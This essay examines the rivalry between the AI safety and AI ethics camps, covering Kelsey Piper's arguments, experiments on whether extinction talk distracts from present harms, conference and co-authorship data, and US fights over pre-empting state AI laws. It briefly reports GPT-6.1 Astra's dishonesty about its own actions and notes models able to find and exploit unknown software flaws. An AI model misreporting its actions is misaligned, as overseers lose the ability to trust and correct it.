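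The newsletter is a good answer to critics who think powerful AI is impossible, or who expect a stock market crash to make the problem go away, but a poor one to Lazar and colleagues. They accepted that dangerous AI might come, but thought it would take a scientific advance that nobody could predict, and that more urgent harms should come first. If dangerous AI is fifty years away, their priorities can be right even if all of Piper's premises are true. Marcus and Cotra could likewise agree about what is possible and still give a government very different advice about what to do this year.

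Marcus is also a convenient choice of sceptic. The podcast episode *The AI Skeptics* (The Last Invention, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. Marcus thinks the industry is on the wrong technical path, and the columnist Ed Zitron thinks AI is a con. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 article with Lazar, expects AI to be powerful but to spread slowly, because institutions change slowly. His view is probably the hardest of the three for Piper to answer, but she chose Marcus as her sceptic in 2024 and criticised Zitron in 2026, and did not address Narayanan's view in either piece.

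### Disliking AI and judging it useless

In *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* (December 2025), Piper complained that people let their feelings about AI decide their forecasts. People who hate it conclude that it won't matter economically ("I wish that were how hating things worked," she wrote), while people who like technology expect it to make everyone richer without much disruption. She thought it reasonable to dislike AI, but said that whether it is bad is a separate question from whether it works.

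She also called "stochastic parrots" a poetic but misleading name, because it suggests that AI can only repeat what it has been fed. This is a little unfair to Bender, who wrote in an essay with Hanna that the models don't understand or reason. A program could lack understanding and still write sentences nobody has written before.

Piper criticized Zitron in *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, published in The Argument in the spring of 2026. Zitron had written in 2024 that generative AI was "peaking, if it hasn't already peaked", and that it could not do much more than it was already doing. Piper admitted that a bubble had seemed plausible to her too at the time. But the models then improved quickly, and by her figures the cost of using one as capable as GPT-4 fell to about a thousandth of its earlier level. More than half of Americans were using chatbots every week. She thought Zitron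 had changed his argument without admitting it, from saying that AI companies had no real business to saying that they were lying about the business they had.

Zitron bases his accusations on more than the size of the numbers. In *Why Are We Still Doing This?*, from his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, he cites a March 2026 legal filing in which Anthropic's finance chief put its revenue to date at "exceeding" $5 billion. He says the company's earlier statements about annualised revenue add up to more than $6 billion. It is fair to ask Anthropic about the discrepancy, but "exceeding" $5 billion could include $6 billion, and the discrepancy is far from proof of fraud.

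Piper did not argue that the companies were sound investments. She cited an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that OpenAI earned money by running GPT-5 but not enough to recover the full cost of developing it before a newer model replaced it. She thought competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could bankrupt the loser, and that their leaders were not very trustworthy and often oversold their products. *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, a blog post, found her frustration justified but argued that she should not have called Zitron a sceptic, because he starts from his conclusion.

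Both articles are about whether AI is useful and whether the business makes sense. The opening of the 2025 essay mentions extinction only as a line on a chart of possible economic futures, where income per person drops to zero. In the 2026 article, Piper mentions it briefly, saying that consumers gain from the companies' race unless someone builds an AI that can kill us all. A reader could accept everything she says about Zitron and still think that extinction is a fantasy.

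### What progress since 2024 changes

Recent models are evidence against the claim that AI progress has stopped. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (AGI means AI that can do most of what people can). It was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Under OpenAI's rules, a model at that level may be able to break into well-protected systems through previously unknown flaws, without step-by-step human guidance. Anthropic had already held back a model in April because it was so good at finding and exploiting software bugs. Hanna and Bender had dismissed OpenAI's claim that its models could solve problems absent from their training data. Finding a flaw that nobody has found before is such a problem, so a model that can do it is not comparable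 to a Magic 8 Ball.

Progress also makes it harder to argue that the danger is far off, as Lazar and colleagues did. But they also predicted that people would use AI to do harm much sooner than an AI would do harm on its own, and that prediction has held up well. A model that can break into protected systems is an obvious tool for criminals, so evidence that AI is powerful supports their worry as well as Piper's. The more relevant evidence for Piper's worry is how models behave when nobody has asked them to do harm, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty about its own actions. The fast progress was also a setback for Piper, who wrote in 2024 that people worried about AI safety often hoped for slower progress and more time to understand the systems.

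Critics can accept all this and still say that companies oversell AI, because a technology can be both dangerous and worse than advertised. GPT-6 Astra is an example, since its flattering test scores don't make it any less useful to a hacker. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had published the model's best score on each test at any level of effort, and two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, said that such methods are better for marketing.

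Overselling can also do harm. An essay from Harvard's Ash Center argues that promoters try to build a new technology into existing systems early, often before it is ready, so that it is hard to remove later. Even a bad product can then become permanent. For example, a hospital that has replaced its clerks with software can't easily go back if the software turns out to make mistakes.

Piper reported a similar fear in Asterisk among the Open Philanthropy researchers, who worried less about how intelligent AI becomes than about how much of the economy people hand over to it. They feared that if unreliable systems are good enough to sell, companies will put them everywhere, and humanity could "sleepwalk into AI catastrophe", in the words of Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. He and the Ash Center imagine very different outcomes, but both would want the hospital to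 be sure that the software works before it lays off the clerks.

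## What studies and legislation show about whether the camps compete

Critics also charge that concern about extinction risk diverts attention, money or legislation from the harms AI already causes. This could be true even if every warning were sincere and AI were as powerful as its makers say. The charge spread in June 2023, in the weeks after the extinction statement. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, said of the debate over regulation that "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story is being used to hijack attention". Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms, said the science-fiction story "distracts us from those tractable areas that we could start working on today". The editors of Nature wrote that such talk "hinders effective regulation of the societal harms AI is causing right now".

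Some people on the safety side have talked as if present harms could wait. Tegmark, who had asked people to take both kinds of risk seriously, told the news programme Democracy Now! in 2023 that once we are all extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva (2026) quotes this remark in *Whose Safety?* as typical of the movement.

Piper denies that extinction risk is a decoy, but she also thinks the feud persists because attention and money feel scarce. If they are scarce, the critics can be right even if nobody planned a distraction. To find out, one would need to look for losses. Suppose a foundation gives $8 million a year to AI ethics and $2 million to AI safety, then gives each $5 million after the extinction statement. Ethics has lost $3 million to safety. If instead a new donor gives $3 million to safety and the foundation changes nothing, ethics researchers may feel poorer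 but have lost nothing. Ethics funding could also grow from $8 million to $9 million when it would otherwise have grown to $12 million. Nobody can observe the $12 million, so a rise in ethics funding wouldn't refute the critics' charge, though a fall would support it.

### Experiments on public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the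 style of the New York Times so differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of its ability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

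One result did hint at distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). In the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The earlier drop could have been chance, but it is a reason not to treat the question as closed.

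In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally, so many may not have been picturing the end of humanity. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with years of news coverage. Hoes was appropriately cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

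In a much smaller experiment, described on the EA Forum, a student in an AI safety course surveyed 82 people and varied the order of the questions. Those who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about AI bias (a correlation of 0.28). People who answered the safety questions first were no less concerned about bias and no less willing to support research on it, and they were somewhat more willing to support policies against it. But a survey this small could easily have missed a modest distraction effect, and one positive result among several comparisons may be luck.

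Neither experiment made participants choose between the risks, so they could rate both bias and extinction highly. A Senate committee has to divide its limited time between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the same distinction. It says the Zurich result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

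### Five signs from 2023

Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and places himself closer to the safety camp, looked for such effects in late 2023. He collected five kinds of evidence and considered each weak on its own. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper that finds the distraction charge largely unsupported, cites his analysis.

He began with policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Joy Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November better supports the charge, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. But a list of topics is a poor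 measure of effort, because an order can mention every harm while mostly addressing one, and most bills in Congress never become law.

Grunewald then compared Google searches for extinction risk with searches for ethics researchers, their organisations and the harms they study. Most of these searches showed no clear effect. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. He named copyright as the only present harm that may have lost attention, but his table also shows a fall of 0.1 in searches for "AI ethics", with a margin of error that excludes zero. These figures assume that no outside event drove both kinds of search, and Grunewald said this assumption was unlikely to be true.

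Prominent ethics advocates, among them Whittaker and Bender, gained Twitter followers faster while extinction was in the news. This may be weak evidence that their own causes got more attention. If Bender gained followers by arguing against extinction talk, the public was still hearing about extinction.

The evidence on funding is more concrete. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Its grants to Gebru's institute, DAIR, also grew. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so the August grants may reflect plans from before the extinction statement. Grunewald also looked at funders that already supported AI ethics, while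 real competition would show up among donors who might give to either camp.

Grunewald's last comparison was with environmentalism, where people supposedly don't complain that climate change distracts from dirty air or vanishing birds. He didn't trust this comparison, which resembles Piper's, because he thought hardly any environmentalists care only about present damage, and the few who do also make this complaint. He ended up doubting that the argument about distraction was worth having, because people who agreed on the size of the risks would soon agree on how much attention each deserves.

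### Two research communities

Silva and a co-author used a language model to sort the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. AI safety grew from 0.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025 and overtook AI ethics, which stayed at roughly 5 to 7 percent. The number of ethics papers still rose from 318 to 1,213, and the conferences almost tripled in size, so the two fields were not competing for a fixed number of places, though Silva presents the change as one field overshadowing the other. At the large technical conferences alone, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2 percent by 2025.

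The content of the safety papers is more troubling for the safety camp. Only 11 percent mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names a Black community. Silva acknowledges that the definitions explain part of this, because a paper on social bias in language models normally counted as ethics. But they don't explain why people who study the side effects of safety methods, such as hate-speech filters that work badly for speakers of African American English, almost never call those effects a safety problem.

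Very few of the safety papers are about catastrophe either. Only 28, or 1.3 percent, cover controlling AI systems, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Interpretability research, which Piper thought both camps needed, makes up 35 percent. If ethics has lost ground at these conferences, it has been mostly to research that ethics researchers could use.

They may not be using it, because the two groups seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller mapped who had written papers with whom among 4,564 researchers with at least two papers on safety or ethics, and found that over 80 percent of collaborations were within one camp. They could link a safety researcher to an ethics researcher in five or fewer steps, from co-author to co-author, for 16.9 percent of such pairs, while 21.5 percent would be expected if the labels were assigned at random.

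The researchers call the links between the camps fragile because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths across the divide. But the figure is still 52.9 percent when they shuffle the labels, because AI research depends on a few very well-connected people whatever the topic. Their classification also puts 51 percent of these regular authors in neither camp, because their papers contain keywords from both. Many of them may have used a word such as "robustness" without feeling any loyalty to AI safety, but so much overlap would still be unusual in a field split into two opposing camps.

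Co-authorship measures how much the two camps work together, not whether they compete. Two groups can ignore each other for years without either taking funding from the other. Their separation could still make scarcity feel worse, since researchers who never work with the other camp know it mainly through its public statements.

### The fight over state laws

Legislation is a better test of competition, because a bill's supporters usually have to give something up to pass it. The main dispute of 2025 and 2026 was whether Congress should override state AI laws. In May 2025 the progressive campaign group Demand Progress and its allies wrote to Congress opposing a budget provision that would have done so (Demand Progress, 2025). The signers, who included unions, school superintendents and composers, expected to disagree about other parts of the bill but wrote that on this one "we are united".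 The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, and Congress left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill in December. The attorneys general of 36 states, from both parties, also opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, according to a release from their national association, NAAG (*Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*).

Whistleblower groups joined the December fight to defend SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), they praised the law for protecting employees who report such risks even when the company has broken no law. They warned that without it, non-disclosure agreements could keep dangerous practices hidden. Piper had reported on such agreements at OpenAI the year before. But the letter defines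 a catastrophic risk as one that could cause mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage, so the law can help whistleblowers in the safety camp without changing anything for those in the ethics camp. Gebru, whose disputed paper at Google was about the known dangers of language models, probably couldn't have relied on this protection.

Of the episodes covered here, a draft bill from June 2026 comes closest to what the critics feared. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the draft, called the Great American AI Act. It would have required outside audits of the biggest AI developers and barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that she came to support it because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The draft therefore combined a safety measure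 with a ban that would also have overridden a California law requiring companies to summarise their training data.

More than 130 groups asked Congress to reject the Great American AI Act, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). They included large unions and two research institutes that study AI's social effects, AI Now and Data & Society, but also a safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI. Their letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), describes sexual deepfakes and biased hiring alongside chemical and biological weapons. The signers also gave a practical reason to stand together. The draft bill would let states regulate how companies deploy AI but not how they develop it, and the signers thought this distinction would break down in practice. A company has to train a model not to explain how to build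 a bioweapon, and it also has to train a model not to refuse loans because of race. Companies could therefore challenge either kind of state law as a rule about development.

The opponents had different objections. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads Alliance for Secure AI Action, supported the audits but wanted the states to keep leading, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The leaders of two unions gave the bill a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to a few trillion-dollar companies.

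After seven weeks of feedback, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It kept the draft's requirements for audits and for reporting serious incidents, with sharper rules for both, and set a single national standard for catastrophic risk (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". *What They're Saying*, published by Trahan's office, includes his praise along with that of Encode, an advocacy group, and several other safety organisations. Trahan's staff chose the quotations, and none comes from an AI ethics group.

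The revised bill still overrides state law, but mostly laws about the most advanced models, such as SB 53. Safety groups were therefore giving up state laws on their own subject in exchange for a stronger federal one. This version is much better than the June draft for people who care about present harms, which shows that the conflict between the two sets of laws depended on how the sponsors wrote the bill.

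### Anthropic's draft and the power of a few firms

Safety advocates were far less pleased in October 2026, when Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to prove this in federal court. The bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights.

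Nathan Calvin of Encode said Anthropic's draft bill made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that a judge would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model might do to the company and its users, but not the harm of releasing it (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Bullock objected that the evaluators would need no licence and would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

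The critics Hashim quotes come from the safety side. Ethics groups had less reason to fight a draft that left civil-rights law in place. But the episode is some evidence against the view that the safety movement works for the AI companies, because within days its members attacked the company with the best reputation among them.

The two camps have a deeper conflict over how many companies should build advanced AI. A commenter on the question-order experiment noted that many analysts who fear extinction have wanted few developers, because fewer competitors means less of a race. Yet if a handful of firms control AI, workers, customers and governments will find it harder to resist them, which is a central concern of AI ethics. The commenter added that a government truly afraid of extinction might sacrifice significant civil liberties to prevent it. Goodwill can't remove these trade-offs. Tech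 Oversight (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, complained that the June draft would give OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic "more power, not less". The FRONTIER Act at least places its duties on the largest developers, so it shouldn't drive small ones out.

### Coalitions and their price

Distrust of concentrated power also brings people together. In March 2026, Steve Bannon, progressives, unions and faith groups issued a joint declaration of 34 principles for AI, and one of its five themes was avoiding concentration of power (AFP, *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, 2026). In Utah, a bill by state representative Doug Fiefia combined the camps' concerns more directly. It would have required large developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes, as SB 53 does, and for protecting children from harms such as encouragement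 of self-harm (Transformer, *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill*).

Safety advocates now disagree about whether to seek such allies. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that they can't match the industry's money and will need people who are angry about jobs, surveillance and data centres. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement for every grievance about AI would drop extinction from any law it won. This is the distraction charge in reverse, with present harms crowding out the future one. A 2025 poll cited in the article gives him some reason to worry. Existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group, which fits what Hoes and Gilardi's participants said. McCoy sees the same weakness as a reason to seek allies, because Congress will write its AI laws without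 safety advocates if they stay out of ordinary politics.
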